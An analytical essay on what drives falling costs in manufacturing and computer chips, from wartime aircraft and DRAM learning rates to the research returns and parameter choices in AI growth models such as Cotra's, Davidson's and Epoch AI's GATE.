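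Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, added archival records of investment and ship quality. The estimated rate of learning depended heavily on whether the equation included investment, and part of the measured productivity gain came at the expense of quality. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer interpreted the results as showing that productivity rose mostly because of the larger capital stock. An earlier draft, Thompson (1997), was more definite about Calship, one of the largest yards. Output per worker there rose with the amount of capital and with the probability that a ship would develop serious fractures. Together with new production technology and changes in capacity use, these accounted for virtually all of the gain.

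This is a reason to trust some of the three wartime datasets more than others. Experience has its largest share, two thirds, in the data on labour hours, which leave out the cost of machinery. Its share is below half in the two datasets that measure total costs or prices. The price of a chip also has to cover the factory's equipment, so the lower shares are the better guide.

New machinery can also explain progress that seems to come with time. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite Bahk and Gort's study of new plants, in which the effect of calendar time disappeared or reversed when the equation included the age of the equipment. If the same is true of chip factories, some of the progress that modellers attribute to time comes from equipment makers' research. An AI boom could bring those companies more customers and larger research budgets.

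### What Boeing learned

Machinery cannot explain all of the fall in labour hours at Boeing's main factory in Seattle. Each B-17 bomber delivered in September 1941 took about 143,000 hours of direct labour, compared with about 15,300 by August 1944. Mishina searched company and air force records for the cause and ruled out most of the obvious candidates.

Boeing had 96% of its wartime investment in the factory in place by the end of 1942. It had planned for the factory to produce 75 planes a month, but in March 1944 the factory produced 362. The number of direct workers had peaked in February 1942, and skilled workers left for the armed forces or became supervisors, so in 1944 much of the workforce had worked in a factory for only a year or two. The bomber had not become easier to build either. Boeing made more than 1,500 engineering changes to the mass-produced versions, mostly at the request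 of combat units, and many of these changes added weapons.

What did change was how quickly each plane moved through the building. The number of unfinished planes in a factory is:

planes in progress = months each plane spends in the factory × planes completed per month

In late 1942 a plane spent an average of 1.48 months in the factory, and in 1944 it spent 0.48. At the peak rate of 362 planes a month, the factory would have needed room for about 540 unfinished planes at the 1942 speed, but only about 170 at the 1944 speed. The superintendent of tooling gave much of the credit to better tools, which made parts more interchangeable and saved workers from reworking them during assembly.

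So most of what Boeing had learned was in its tools and methods rather than its workers' manual skill. Levitt, List and Syverson found something similar in a modern car factory, which added a second shift partway through the year. After a week of training, the new workers' defect rate on their first full day matched that of the experienced first shift. Such knowledge can survive high staff turnover, and it can spread to another factory more easily than manual skill can.

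The end of the B-17 programme is harder to reconcile with Wright's law. As Boeing cut production and began converting the factory to a newer bomber, the labour needed for each B-17 rose to about 21,400 hours in December 1944, 39% more than in August. Cumulative production was still growing, so Wright's law predicts that the hours would keep falling. Mishina rejected cumulative production as the cause of the improvement, but Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer did not find the same pattern in their wider data, and Ford's armoured car is a clear counterexample. The conversion may also have disrupted work on the B-17, so this one reversal shouldn't count for much against 152 series. But it does show that a fall in demand can raise unit costs, which neither Wright's law nor Moore's law allows for.

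### Learning under pressure

The assumption that orders did not depend on cost is weakest for individual factories. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, argues that the military gave more orders to the aircraft factories it expected to deliver faster. In ordinary learning regressions on these factories, productivity diverged before orders did, a sign that productivity was affecting production. This is a problem for Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer because most of their labour series describe a particular aircraft at a particular factory.

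Ilzetzki addresses this with an instrumental variable. He predicts demand for each production line from the national output of the same broad type of aircraft, such as fighters or bombers, at all other factories. Military strategy determined whether the country needed more bombers, largely regardless of any one factory's efficiency. The data cover 61 factories and 83 models of aircraft. The outcome is total factor productivity, or output relative to capital and labour together, so extra machinery does not count as learning.

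In the average factory, productivity rose by about a third of a percent for each 1% increase in demand. This supports the view that higher demand lowers costs, even after allowing for reverse causality and investment. But the figure is not an experience exponent, which would relate productivity to the factory's cumulative output.

The effect was also much stronger in factories that were short of capacity. After the same increase in demand, productivity growth over the next year was 60% to 100% higher in factories that had used their capital or labour more intensively at the start of the war. Ilzetzki argues that a factory with idle machines can meet new orders by using them, while a full one has to find a better method. High-demand factories that were already under pressure seem to have been more likely to switch from nearly handmade production to standardised production lines. Those running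 at high capacity moved about 10% of their production hours to outside plants within six months and kept absenteeism lower than other factories did.

In Wright's law, an extra unit adds the same amount to experience whether the factory is busy or half empty. If Ilzetzki's result carries over to chips, an exponent estimated from ordinary years would understate the effect of a boom that fills factories. It may not carry over fully, because the aircraft industry was young and many of its factories had yet to adopt mass production, whereas chip factories are already highly automated. Also, higher productivity lowers prices only if sellers pass on the savings. By the end of the war, the law limited aircraft makers' markups to 4%. Nvidia faces no such limit, and buyers competing for scarce chips may pay more even as the cost of making them falls.

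### Progress before production

None of the wartime studies can separate research from experience. Federal research grew quickly during the war, but Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer could not find monthly data on research spending for individual products. If research lowered costs, leaving it out probably exaggerates the effects of both experience and time, because research grew along with both. The researchers doubt that this explains their results, since much military research aimed to make weapons better and may have made them more expensive.

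Research that improves the product is central for chips. A faster chip that costs more to make can still deliver cheaper computation, as Nvidia's H100 did compared with the P100. A study of Indian firms by Dosi, Grazzi and Mathew, which Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite, did not adjust costs for quality. It found that the cost per unit in research-intensive industries tended to rise as production accumulated, apparently because research was improving the products. Research could likewise appear to make chip technology worse if a researcher measured the cost of a chip instead of the cost of its computation.

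The clearest evidence that technology can improve without production comes from the period before a product goes on sale. Funk and Magee found significant progress at this stage, which commercial production cannot have caused because there was none. Wright's law does not apply at zero cumulative production, since there is nothing to double. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer conclude that something other than production experience drove most progress at this stage, and that research may remain the main driver later.

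This is good evidence against the strongest version of Wright's law, in which all progress comes from production. It is weaker evidence about AI chips, which companies already make in large numbers. A new chip-making process improves in the laboratory before it produces anything for sale, but revenue from earlier chips helps pay for that work. Progress made before one generation enters production can therefore still depend on production of the previous generation.

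### Research that follows sales

Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen found that research and production were also linked within a single company, a large maker of specialty chemicals. They argue that the link exists because production affects how much a company can expect to gain from research.

Suppose a research project costs $1 million and would save $1 on every unit. It is worth funding only if the company expects to make more than a million units, and a product that has sold well in the past is more likely to reach that number. A plot of cost against cumulative production would show a convincing experience curve, even though the savings came entirely from research and not from practice on the factory floor.

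If research drives costs down, expected sales matter more than past ones. A chip company with firm orders for the next five years could increase research before making any extra chips. A surge that the company expects to end within a year would prompt much less research, even if it doubled cumulative production. Wright's law instead predicts no extra fall in costs in the first case until production rises, and the usual fall from a doubling of production in the second. The research-driven rule handles both cases correctly only if the modeller ties research spending to expected sales instead of current revenue.

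The war may have been a poor test of this mechanism. Wartime contracts let the government renegotiate payments once it knew a supplier's actual costs, so a manufacturer that spent money to lower its costs could not count on keeping the savings. The prospect of further orders gave it some incentive to cut costs, but a chip company that sets its own prices has a stronger one. If much of the effect of production on cost works through research, the wartime exponents may understate how strongly chip costs respond to demand.

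## What does the record of the chip industry show?

Experience lowers the cost of making a given chip. In studies of memory chips, the cost fell by about 20% with each doubling of output. But most of the long-run fall in the cost of computation has come from replacing each generation of chips with a better one. New generations depend on research, which had to grow about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 to keep chip density rising at a steady rate. It is much less clear from the record how quickly progress would respond to a sudden change in research, or how closely research follows chip sales.

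### Yield and the cost of a working chip

A chip factory prints many copies of a chip on each wafer, tests them and discards those that don't work. The fraction that work is the yield, so

cost per working chip = cost of a wafer ÷ (chips per wafer × yield)

Suppose a wafer costs $10,000 to process and holds 100 chips. At a yield of 10%, ten chips work and each costs $1,000. At 90%, each costs $111, although the design and wafer cost are the same.

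*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as much as 90% of a new chip's output may be defective at first, compared with under 10% once the factory has more experience. Engineers use information from each production run to adjust the next.

But yield cannot exceed 100%, so a factory that has reached 90% can cut its costs by only another 10% by raising yield. At a learning rate of 20%, the ninefold fall in the example would take about ten doublings of cumulative output, or roughly a 900-fold increase. After that, costs could keep falling at that learning rate only if something else improved, such as how many wafers each machine processes in an hour.

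The yield of the silicon that does the arithmetic also matters less for an AI chip than it did for older chips. Epoch AI estimates that this silicon accounts for about $900 of the $6,400 production cost of Nvidia's B200. Raising its yield from 60% to 90% would cut that $900 to $600 and make the whole module less than 5% cheaper. Memory and packaging each cost more than this silicon and have their own yields, so the total effect of experience could be larger.

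### Learning within a generation of memory chips

Irwin and Klenow studied computer memory (DRAM) using quarterly sales by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992. The data cover seven generations of chips, from 4K (about 4,000 bits) to 16M (about 16 million bits), each with four times the capacity of the last. DRAM suits such a study because different firms' chips are nearly interchangeable, so quality differences do not distort the comparison.

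The firms did not publish their costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares. In their model, each firm chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' output as given, which implies

marginal cost = price × (1 − market share ÷ elasticity of demand)

At the assumed demand elasticity of 1.8, a firm with the whole market has a marginal cost of 44% of the price, and a firm with a tenth of the market has one of 94%. If ten equal firms replaced a monopoly, the price would fall by 53% even without any learning. Correcting for market share matters because a single firm usually introduced each generation of chips and later faced up to 20 competitors.

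The cost in this formula is the current cost of making another chip minus the future savings the firm expects from the experience it gains. A firm may therefore sell a new chip for less than it currently costs to make, so the later fall in prices can understate the fall in costs.

The estimated learning rates averaged 20% and ranged from 10% to 27%. The industry had long quoted 28%, which came from comparing average prices with total output in the 1960s and 1970s.

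Firms also learned from one another. A chip that a firm made itself added about three times as much to its experience as a chip made by another firm, whether domestic or foreign. Other firms still contributed most of the experience, because they made most of the chips. For example, if a firm makes a tenth of the world's output and each chip from another firm counts as 0.3 of one of its own, about 73% of its experience comes from other firms. This supports using worldwide production to measure experience in a growth model, although a firm whose own output surged would gain the most.

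Adding a time trend lowered the average learning rate only slightly, to 18%. The results for some generations changed much more:

| Generation | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with one |
|---|---|---|
| 64K | 23% | 22% |
| 256K | 20% | 21% |
| 1M | 18% | 1% |
| 4M | 19% | 32% |
| 16M | 16% | 7% |

The 4M equation implies that time alone raises costs by about 17% a quarter, which is hard to believe. As with the wartime records, the average across products is more reliable than the estimate for any one product.

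Irwin and Klenow also lacked data on the research that firms did after production began, so some of what they measured as learning may be research. They quote IBM engineers who regularly compared the causes of defects at a German and an American plant and quickly copied successful fixes from one to the other. This work requires both defects from production and engineers to study them.

### What carries over to the next generation

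Experience making one generation of DRAM chips gave an economically significant benefit to the next in only two of seven cases. Making 4K chips helped with 16K chips, and making 256K chips helped with 1M chips. The two newest generations showed no such benefit.

The test relies on how fast costs fall when a new chip goes into production. Suppose a firm has already made 100 million of the old chip. If making an old chip adds as much useful experience as making a new one, the first million new chips add only 1% to the firm's experience, and costs should barely fall. If the old chips add no useful experience, the firm's experience doubles many times over the same million chips, and costs should fall steeply. For most generations, the data fitted the second pattern better.

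The pattern of firms entering and leaving the market supports the same conclusion. When the industry moved from 16K to 64K chips, seven firms with no experience of the 16K chip entered, and five firms left.

The test could miss one kind of carry-over. If old experience lowered a firm's costs for the new chip by the same percentage throughout production, the equation would attribute the saving to the firm's starting level. N2, a recent process from TSMC, which makes chips that other companies design, may be an example. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reports that two quarters before mass production, N2 had fewer defects than three predecessors at the same stage, even though it used a new type of transistor. Since mass production had not begun, the improvement must have come from development work, experience with older processes, or both.

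If little carries over, learning in the factory adds little to the long-run trend, because each new chip starts again at the top of its own curve. The DRAM data contain six fourfold increases in capacity over about 17.5 years. If each chip eventually sold for the same price as its predecessor, the price per bit would have fallen at a continuous rate of

6 × ln 4 ÷ 17.5 = 0.48 a year

The long-run rate for DRAM in the data of Lafond and colleagues is 0.446. Greater capacity per chip could by itself account for the whole trend, although the two datasets cover different years and assuming equal prices is a simplification. In that case, the long-run exponent of 0.68 for DRAM would mostly measure progress between generations. A learning rate of 20% within a generation corresponds to an exponent of only 0.32.

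### Newer evidence from contract factories

More recent data give a similar learning rate, but only under certain assumptions about who learns from whom. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) studies foundries, which make chips for companies without their own factories. It uses 17,089 survey responses from buyers between 2004 and 2019, excluding memory chips. The data identify the country where each order was manufactured but not the foundry, so the study treats each country as one producer.

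| Output that counts as experience | Learning rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The country's own output of the same technology | 4.5% | 3.6% to 5.4% |
| Also its output of other technologies | 12.4% | 6.3% to 18.1% |
| Also other countries' output of the same technology | 22.3% | 16.4% to 27.9% |

The estimates differ because countries that adopted a technology late started with lower prices. China entered one market well below the prices of the early producers, Taiwan and Japan, and its price then fell slowly. Compared with China's own output alone, that slow fall suggests little learning. But if China had already benefited from Taiwanese and Japanese experience, its low starting price is also evidence of learning.

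The low starting price could have other causes. Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule out early subsidies, although several other latecomers followed the same pattern. Foundries around the world also buy equipment from the same suppliers, so a better machine can lower costs everywhere. The researchers acknowledge that their cross-border effect may include these shared gains as well as learning by doing, so some of the 22% may come from equipment makers' research.

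In the third version, a domestic wafer made with another technology adds 18% as much experience as a domestic wafer made with the same technology, and a foreign wafer made with the same technology adds 14% as much. So some experience seems to carry over between technologies, unlike in most DRAM generations. By contrast, the abstract of *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, another study of DRAM, reports that accounting for each firm's several products lowered the estimated learning effects. It also reports that learning was faster early in a chip's life, as the limit on yield would suggest.

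The foundry study measures the price of a wafer, not of a working chip. Foundries and buyers share the risk of low yields, so buyers may gain from better yields even when the wafer price stays the same. The cost per working chip could therefore fall by more than 22% with each doubling.

### The research behind Moore's law

The main evidence on progress between generations is the study by Bloom and colleagues, which found the 18-fold rise in research. Its wage-adjusted measure of research covers 30 chip firms and 11 makers of chip equipment. Because firms such as IBM and Samsung also do unrelated research, Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate the share that concerned semiconductors.

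The size of the increase depends on which research counts. The last two columns below are simple arithmetic on the published growth rates, assuming that λ is 1 and chip density grew 35% a year:

| Research included | Increase, 1971–2014 | Yearly growth | φ | Returns to research, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the semiconductor share at every firm | 8-fold | 4.8% | 0.14 | 7.3 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 0.19 | 5.1 |
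| All research at specialist chip firms, with conglomerates and memory makers given less weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 0.22 | 4.6 |
| Only the semiconductor share at Intel | 347-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 | 2.6 |

The Intel figure does not represent the industry well, because Intel did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971 and its research budget grew with the company. The other three measures give an r of roughly 5 to 7. That range does not account for errors in measuring progress, since Bloom and colleagues assumed constant progress of 35% a year instead of estimating how the rate varied.

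Ideas from other industries could also make r too high. If a discovery in materials science improves chips, the calculation counts the gain as a result of chip companies' own research. Bloom and colleagues point out that this cannot explain their main finding, that research productivity is falling, because outside help would make research look more productive. But a modeller who uses r to predict the effect of a larger chip research budget needs to know how much progress that budget would produce on its own.

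By this measure, progress gets harder much more slowly in chips than in other fields. φ is 3.4 for the American economy and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields. Research productivity in chips still fell quickly because research, and therefore chip density, grew so fast.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether a constant percentage gain is the right yardstick. By its count, chips had become 32 million times as dense as in 1970, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first one did. On that view, it is unsurprising that a doubling now takes more researchers. This is a fair objection to describing researchers as less productive, but it does not affect a growth model's forecast of price-performance, which depends on how much research the next doubling will take.

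### What steady progress cannot reveal

The history of Moore's law lets us estimate the ratio λ/φ, but not λ and φ separately. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 for their main results, partly because economists do not agree on its value, and checked those results with λ at 0.75. They also argue that wages already adjust for the lower quality of additional researchers, since less talented people earn less.

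All of the combinations below give density growth of 35% a year when research grows 6.8% a year:

| λ | φ | Immediate effect of doubling research on the rate of progress | Years to close half the gap to a new steady rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | +100% | 10 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | +68% | 14 |
| 0.14 | 0.03 | +10% | 73 |
| 0 | 0 | None | Rate never changes |

The last column comes from the growth equation for the research-driven rule. When growth is slightly above or below its steady rate, the gap closes at a rate of λ × g_I, where g_I is the growth rate of research. With λ = 1, that rate is 6.8% a year, so half the gap closes in about ten years.

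The bottom row is Moore's law, under which the 18-fold increase in research is irrelevant. The third row uses the default λ in *GATE*. All four rows fit the 43 years of steady growth equally well, but they imply very different effects from a sudden rise in research.

Companies are unlikely to have spent so much on research that did nothing, so the bottom row is probably not literally true. But λ could easily be well below 1 in a boom. Bloom and colleagues note that duplicated work and a shortage of talent matter more when research doubles within a year than when it grows gradually. Even if λ = 1 describes the long-run history, it could overstate progress in the first few years of a surge.

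Assuming constant 35% growth also removes information about how the rate of progress changed when research sped up or slowed down, which a better estimate of λ would need.

### Roadmaps and slower density gains

Bloom and colleagues also mention that the industry treats Moore's law as a target, which may partly explain the steady progress. The estimate of λ/φ could still be right. If companies spent only what they needed to stay on schedule, their rising budgets would measure how much harder progress had become. The estimate would be wrong if research also grew for other reasons, such as designing more varieties of chip or protecting a market position. Staying on schedule would then have required less research than companies did, and r would be higher.

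A shared schedule makes λ harder to estimate. After a lucky discovery, a company can meet its target with less research instead of moving faster. Progress then stays smooth while research varies, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that research has little effect.

Companies still publish such targets, but the density gains are now much smaller. TSMC says in *An Innovation Pioneer* that A14, a process due to enter production in 2028, will fit over 20% more logic than N2 into the same area. N2 offers up to 20% more than a version of the previous process, according to Tom's Hardware. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®– TSMC 2025 Technology Symposium* describes the improvements planned for A14 as essentially the same as those for N2.

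N2 entered production in late 2025, so a 20% gain by 2028 is about 6% to 9% a year. Doubling every two years would have raised density by 100% to 180% over that period. The comparison is not exact, because Bloom and colleagues counted the transistors on a whole processor. That count can also rise if the chip gets bigger or if companies join several pieces of silicon in one package, as Nvidia now does in the B200. But the gap is large enough that a modeller should not assume density still grows 35% a year.

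The slowdown could mean that each improvement now takes much more research, or that transistors are approaching a physical limit. *Below the Surface* (2026) describes Moore's law as a case where both explanations apply and are hard to separate. More money would help with the first problem but not the second. Price-performance can still grow through better designs and cheaper packaging, which density doesn't measure.

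### Whether production pays for research

Even if experience fades between generations, sales can lower the cost of future chips by paying for research. Siebert and Zulehner build this link into a model of the DRAM industry. They had no data on research spending for individual generations, so they inferred it from firms' decisions to enter the market, leave it or produce more. The model explains the firms' behaviour plausibly, but it assumes that firms need to recoup their research costs, so it is not independent evidence that sales drive research.

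The high cost of factories makes expected volume even more important. A new factory costs about $20 billion, according to Bown and Wang (2024). If it processes 50,000 wafers a month for four years, the factory alone costs about $8,300 per wafer. At half that volume, it costs about $16,700. A company that doubts it can fill the factory has little reason to develop the process.

Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand explains why chip research grew so quickly. Chips are useful in so many products that companies kept paying for improvements even as each one took more research. In this account, production and research are parts of the same causal chain. *Moore's Law and Learning by Doing* instead links computer makers' growing efficiency directly to their cumulative experience. Steady growth in sales and research would fit either explanation.

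Research spending can, however, grow without a matching rise in sales. Goldberg and colleagues report that research has become a growing share of chip firms' expenses. Governments also pay for some of it. Of the 58 semiconductor policies that the study identified between 2010 and 2022, 30 supported research, development or innovation.

Research spending can also lag behind sales of a particular product. *GATE* lists research spending in 2022 of $17.5 billion at Intel, $5.5 billion at TSMC, $5.3 billion at Nvidia and $3.4 billion at ASML, which makes chip-printing machines. A surge in AI chip sales would raise some of these budgets more than others. Nvidia could spend its extra profits on better designs, but new manufacturing processes depend more on the revenue of TSMC and its equipment suppliers, which also comes from chips for phones, computers and other products. If AI chips provided a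 quarter of the revenue that pays for process research, doubling AI chip sales would raise that revenue by only 25%.

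## Which rule do AI growth models use, and how are the numbers set?

In Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of AI timelines, computation gets cheaper at a fixed rate over time. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff and Epoch AI's *GATE*, the rate depends on research instead. Chip production doesn't directly lower the cost of computation in any of the three. With *GATE*'s default settings, switching from time to research hardly changes a ten-year forecast. The forecast depends much more on λ, the strength of the response to extra research spending, and *GATE*'s value for λ comes from a chess program.

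### A fixed halving time

Cotra wanted to know when someone could afford to train an AI system that could transform the economy. The computation in a training run is the money spent on it multiplied by the FLOP each dollar buys, with an adjustment for better algorithms. According to Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, Cotra's best guess is that FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, a continuous growth rate of 28% a year, until it approaches a maximum.

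Cotra's model starts hardware price-performance at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2025 and caps it at 10^24. Reaching the cap would require a 2.5-million-fold improvement, or about 21 doublings, which would take 53 years at full speed. The cap therefore has little effect on forecasts for the next two or three decades, when the rule is simply Moore's law.

Cotra did not claim to have studied price-performance closely. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra spent relatively little time on it and most of the time on how much computation a transformative system would need. The blogger nostalgebraist later objected that the whole model amounted to the assumption that Moore's law would continue indefinitely.

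So far, the price forecast has held up better than other parts of the model. John Crox compared Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) discusses the results. Both forecasters were fairly close on FLOP per dollar and on companies' willingness to spend. Their large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to grow about 30% a year but which grew about 200%. Over ten years, 30% annual growth produces a 14-fold gain, while 200% produces a gain of about 59,000-fold. By comparison, replacing Cotra's halving time with Epoch AI's recent estimate of 49% growth a year raises the ten-year gain in price-performance from 16-fold to 54-fold.

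Another criticism applies to any model with a fixed trend. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it gave the halving time a single value instead of a distribution that could change over time. A forecaster could fix this and still use Moore's law by drawing the halving time at random in each simulation. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model*, a later forecast similar to Cotra's, lets the user adjust price-performance, but separately from investment.

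### How Davidson estimated the returns to research

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. The model's median estimate is three years. Research budgets and the share of research done by AI could both change quickly in that time, so a price trend that ignores research would leave out much of what Davidson wanted to study.

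Davidson uses the cumulative form of the research-driven rule, in which FLOP per dollar grows r times as fast as cumulative research spending. To estimate r, Davidson divided one historical growth rate by the other:

| Period | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Growth of cumulative research | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| Both periods together | 53% | 7.9% | 6.7 |
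| Graphics chips only, 2006–2022 | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

Davidson took the dollar amounts for research spending behind the study by Bloom and colleagues, extended them past 2015 and corrected them for inflation. Unlike Bloom and colleagues, Davidson did not divide the spending by wages. The first three rows use FLOP per dollar for only three years (1970, 2008 and 2018), which Davidson took from an appendix to Cotra's report. The last row uses Epoch AI's data on graphics chips, and Davidson adopted that row's r of 5.2 as the central estimate.

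Only the 5.2 in Davidson's range of 4.3 to 7.1 comes from the graphics chip data, though *GATE* cites the whole range as if it did. The ends of the range come from the other series, in different decades, so the range shows how much r has varied over time and between datasets, and is not a confidence interval for graphics chips.

The table contains some evidence for the research-driven rule over a fixed trend. After 2008, research and price-performance both grew more slowly. If r had stayed at 7.1, the slowdown in research alone would have cut the growth of FLOP per dollar from 61% to about 38%. Growth actually fell to 23%, so the rule accounts for a little over half of the slowdown, whereas a fixed trend accounts for none of it. Davidson gives this as a reason to prefer the rule. But it is a single comparison between two periods, and r had to fall by 40% to fit the second one.

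A larger uncertainty is which research to count. Davidson used spending on semiconductor research, which was about $80 billion in 2022. Research on computing and electronics together would come to perhaps $400 billion, and research specifically on AI chips was probably only a few billion. AI chip research may be more relevant for the next few years, while designers can still adapt existing manufacturing processes to AI, but progress over decades depends on the broader categories.

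This choice can change r a lot. By Davidson's figures, Nvidia's research spending grew 14% a year from 2005 to 2021. If Nvidia's research had produced all of the 28% growth in the last row, r would be 2 instead of 5.2. That is too low for the industry as a whole, because Nvidia relied on better processes from TSMC and better machines from ASML. But 5.2 may be too high for a boom in which most of the extra money goes to chip designers.

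Davidson considers the rule the best available model of research, mainly because the alternatives fit the evidence worse. The estimate of r attributes all progress to research. If half of the growth in FLOP per dollar came from production experience or discoveries in other fields, r for research alone would be 2.6.

### Slow responses and physical limits

Davidson's rule responds slowly when research budgets start growing faster, because a few larger budgets hardly change the cumulative total.

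Davidson guesses that once governments and companies recognise AI's economic potential, research spending could grow 17% a year, up from about 5%. The guess comes from loose analogies. US defence research spending grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research spending grew 36% a year from a small base. Research spending at the chip companies ASML and Nvidia had recently grown 17% to 19% a year, but TSMC's had grown only 4% to 5%. Davidson would be surprised by growth below 8% or above 35% a year.

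With r at 5.2, growth of 17% a year in research spending eventually makes FLOP per dollar grow 88% a year. The increase is gradual because the growth rate of cumulative research is this year's spending divided by the total so far, which rises slowly from 5% towards 17%. Price-performance would grow 26% a year at first, 44% after five years and 61% after ten, all as continuous rates. Davidson suspects that this gradual increase makes the model too cautious, since budgets could also jump in a single year.

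Those figures leave out research done by AI. In the full model, AI gradually takes over research tasks, which raises the effective research input even if human spending doesn't increase. Davidson finds that this starts to matter, relative to rising human investment, when AI has automated about a quarter of cognitive tasks. The model calculates how much research AI does, but Davidson sets the growth of human research spending by hand.

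The model also makes r fall towards zero as FLOP per dollar approaches physical limits. Davidson did not study how close chips are to those limits. He gives three replies to the objection that the model therefore expects too much progress: the rule already makes each doubling harder than the last, the falling r makes it harder still, and a new kind of hardware might improve faster than today's chips. The first two replies concern how quickly progress slows and do not help locate the limit. The third is possible, but the historical data on silicon chips cannot support it.

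Production plays no part in the rule. Davidson treats spending on computation as the number of chips and FLOP per dollar as the performance of each chip, which only research improves. The model therefore leaves out learning in the factory and changes in sellers' margins. But r is estimated from prices, which reflect both.

### The numbers in *GATE*

*GATE* uses the research-driven rule with a ceiling:

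growth rate of P = θ × P^(−φ) × I^λ × (log P_max − log P) ÷ (log P_max − log P_0)

P_0 is price-performance at the start of the simulation and P_max is the highest level it can reach. The last fraction is 1 at the start and falls by the same amount with each doubling of P. These are the defaults:

| Quantity | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting price-performance, P_0 | 10^18 FLOP per year per dollar | Speed and price of an H100 |
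| Maximum, P_max | 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar | Energy efficiency of today's type of chip |
| Starting research spending, I | $100 billion a year | Budgets of large chip companies |
| Starting growth of P | 27.5% a year | A doubling time of about 2.5 years |
| λ | 0.14 | Research on a chess program |
| φ | 0.0769 | Davidson's estimate of r |

Epoch AI estimated research spending by starting from Intel's 2022 budget of $17.5 billion. It assumed that about 100 firms do significant hardware research, and that the second-largest budget is half of Intel's, the third-largest a third, and so on. The total is about $90 billion, which Epoch AI rounded up.

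The constant θ then makes the equation produce the observed growth rate at the start:

θ = 0.275 × (10^18)^0.0769 × (10^11)^(−0.14) = 0.192

Setting θ this way makes the $100 billion figure less important. If the true figure were $200 billion, θ would be 9% lower, and a given percentage rise in research would have exactly the same effect on progress. That rise would cost twice as much, however, which matters in *GATE* because the model determines research spending itself. An imaginary planner divides the economy's output between consumption and several kinds of investment, including chips, hardware research and software research, to give households the best long-run consumption.

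For λ, Epoch AI started from an estimate of about 0.4, which Erdil and colleagues found by measuring research labour on Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good records of research effort. Epoch AI multiplied this by 0.35 because higher costs absorb part of any increase in research spending. Doubling spending buys only about 27% more research labour, which speeds up progress by 10%. Epoch AI describes its reliance on the Stockfish figure as weak and gives λ a range of 0.0625 to 1.

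The maximum comes from an estimate that today's type of chip could eventually perform about 5 × 10^15 operations per joule of energy. If electricity fell to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy 3.6 × 10^8 joules, enough for roughly 10^24 operations. Spread over a ten-year chip life, that is 10^23 a year. *GATE* notes that other bottlenecks could stop progress earlier and allows for a maximum 100 times higher or lower.

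The default may be too high, because the efficiency figure is for 4-bit numbers while the starting price-performance is for 16-bit numbers. *GATE* also gives the efficiency at 16 bits, about 3 × 10^14 operations per joule. Using that figure would lower the maximum to about 10^22 and the room for improvement from 100,000-fold to 10,000-fold.

The ceiling slows progress from the first year, even at the default. The first doubling of P lowers P's growth rate by 6% through the ceiling and by 5% through φ. Cotra's cap slows progress only when P is close to it.

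### A return of 5.2 or 1.8

The default φ does not match the default λ. Davidson's r of 5.2 is the long-run return to research, which equals λ/φ. *GATE* calculates φ from it as

φ = 0.4 ÷ 5.2 = 0.0769

But the simulation uses a λ of 0.14, not 0.4, so its long-run return is 0.14/0.0769, or about 1.8.

Davidson measured research in dollars, so 5.2 is already the return to spending, and the φ that matches a λ of 0.14 is 0.14/5.2, or 0.027. The calculation would be consistent if 5.2 were the return to research labour. The return to spending would then be lower than 5.2, because a given percentage rise in spending buys a smaller percentage rise in labour.

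Epoch AI's online documentation for *GATE* avoids the problem by setting the return to 5.2 directly and keeping λ at 0.14, which implies the lower φ. The documentation is undated and doesn't mention the difference, so whether it corrects the paper is unclear. Anyone reproducing *GATE*'s results should check which value the simulation used, especially since the documentation lists the returns to hardware and software research among the model's most important settings.

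In the long run the difference is large. If research spending grew 10% a year, an illustrative rate about twice the recent one, and there were no ceiling, price-performance would eventually grow 18% a year with a return of 1.8 and 52% with a return of 5.2. But with λ at 0.14, growth would take about 36 years to move halfway from its starting rate of 27.5% to 18%, and about 76 years to move halfway to 52%. The next table shows how many times price-performance would multiply over shorter periods, with the same starting growth rate and the same growth in research spending.

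| Rule | 10 years, no ceiling | 20 years, no ceiling | 10 years, *GATE*'s ceiling | 20 years, *GATE*'s ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 16 | 240 | 12 | 79 |
| *GATE* paper: λ = 0.14, return 1.8 | 14 | 180 | 11 | 70 |
| *GATE* documentation: λ = 0.14, return 5.2 | 17 | 350 | 12 | 100 |
| Davidson's basic rule: λ = 1, return 5.2 | 29 | 2,200 | 20 | 430 |

Over ten years, the first three rows give similar results. Correcting φ raises the result by less than a fifth, and replacing the research-driven rule with Moore's law changes it just as little. Over twenty years, adding the ceiling to Moore's law reduces the gain by a factor of three, a larger effect than correcting φ.

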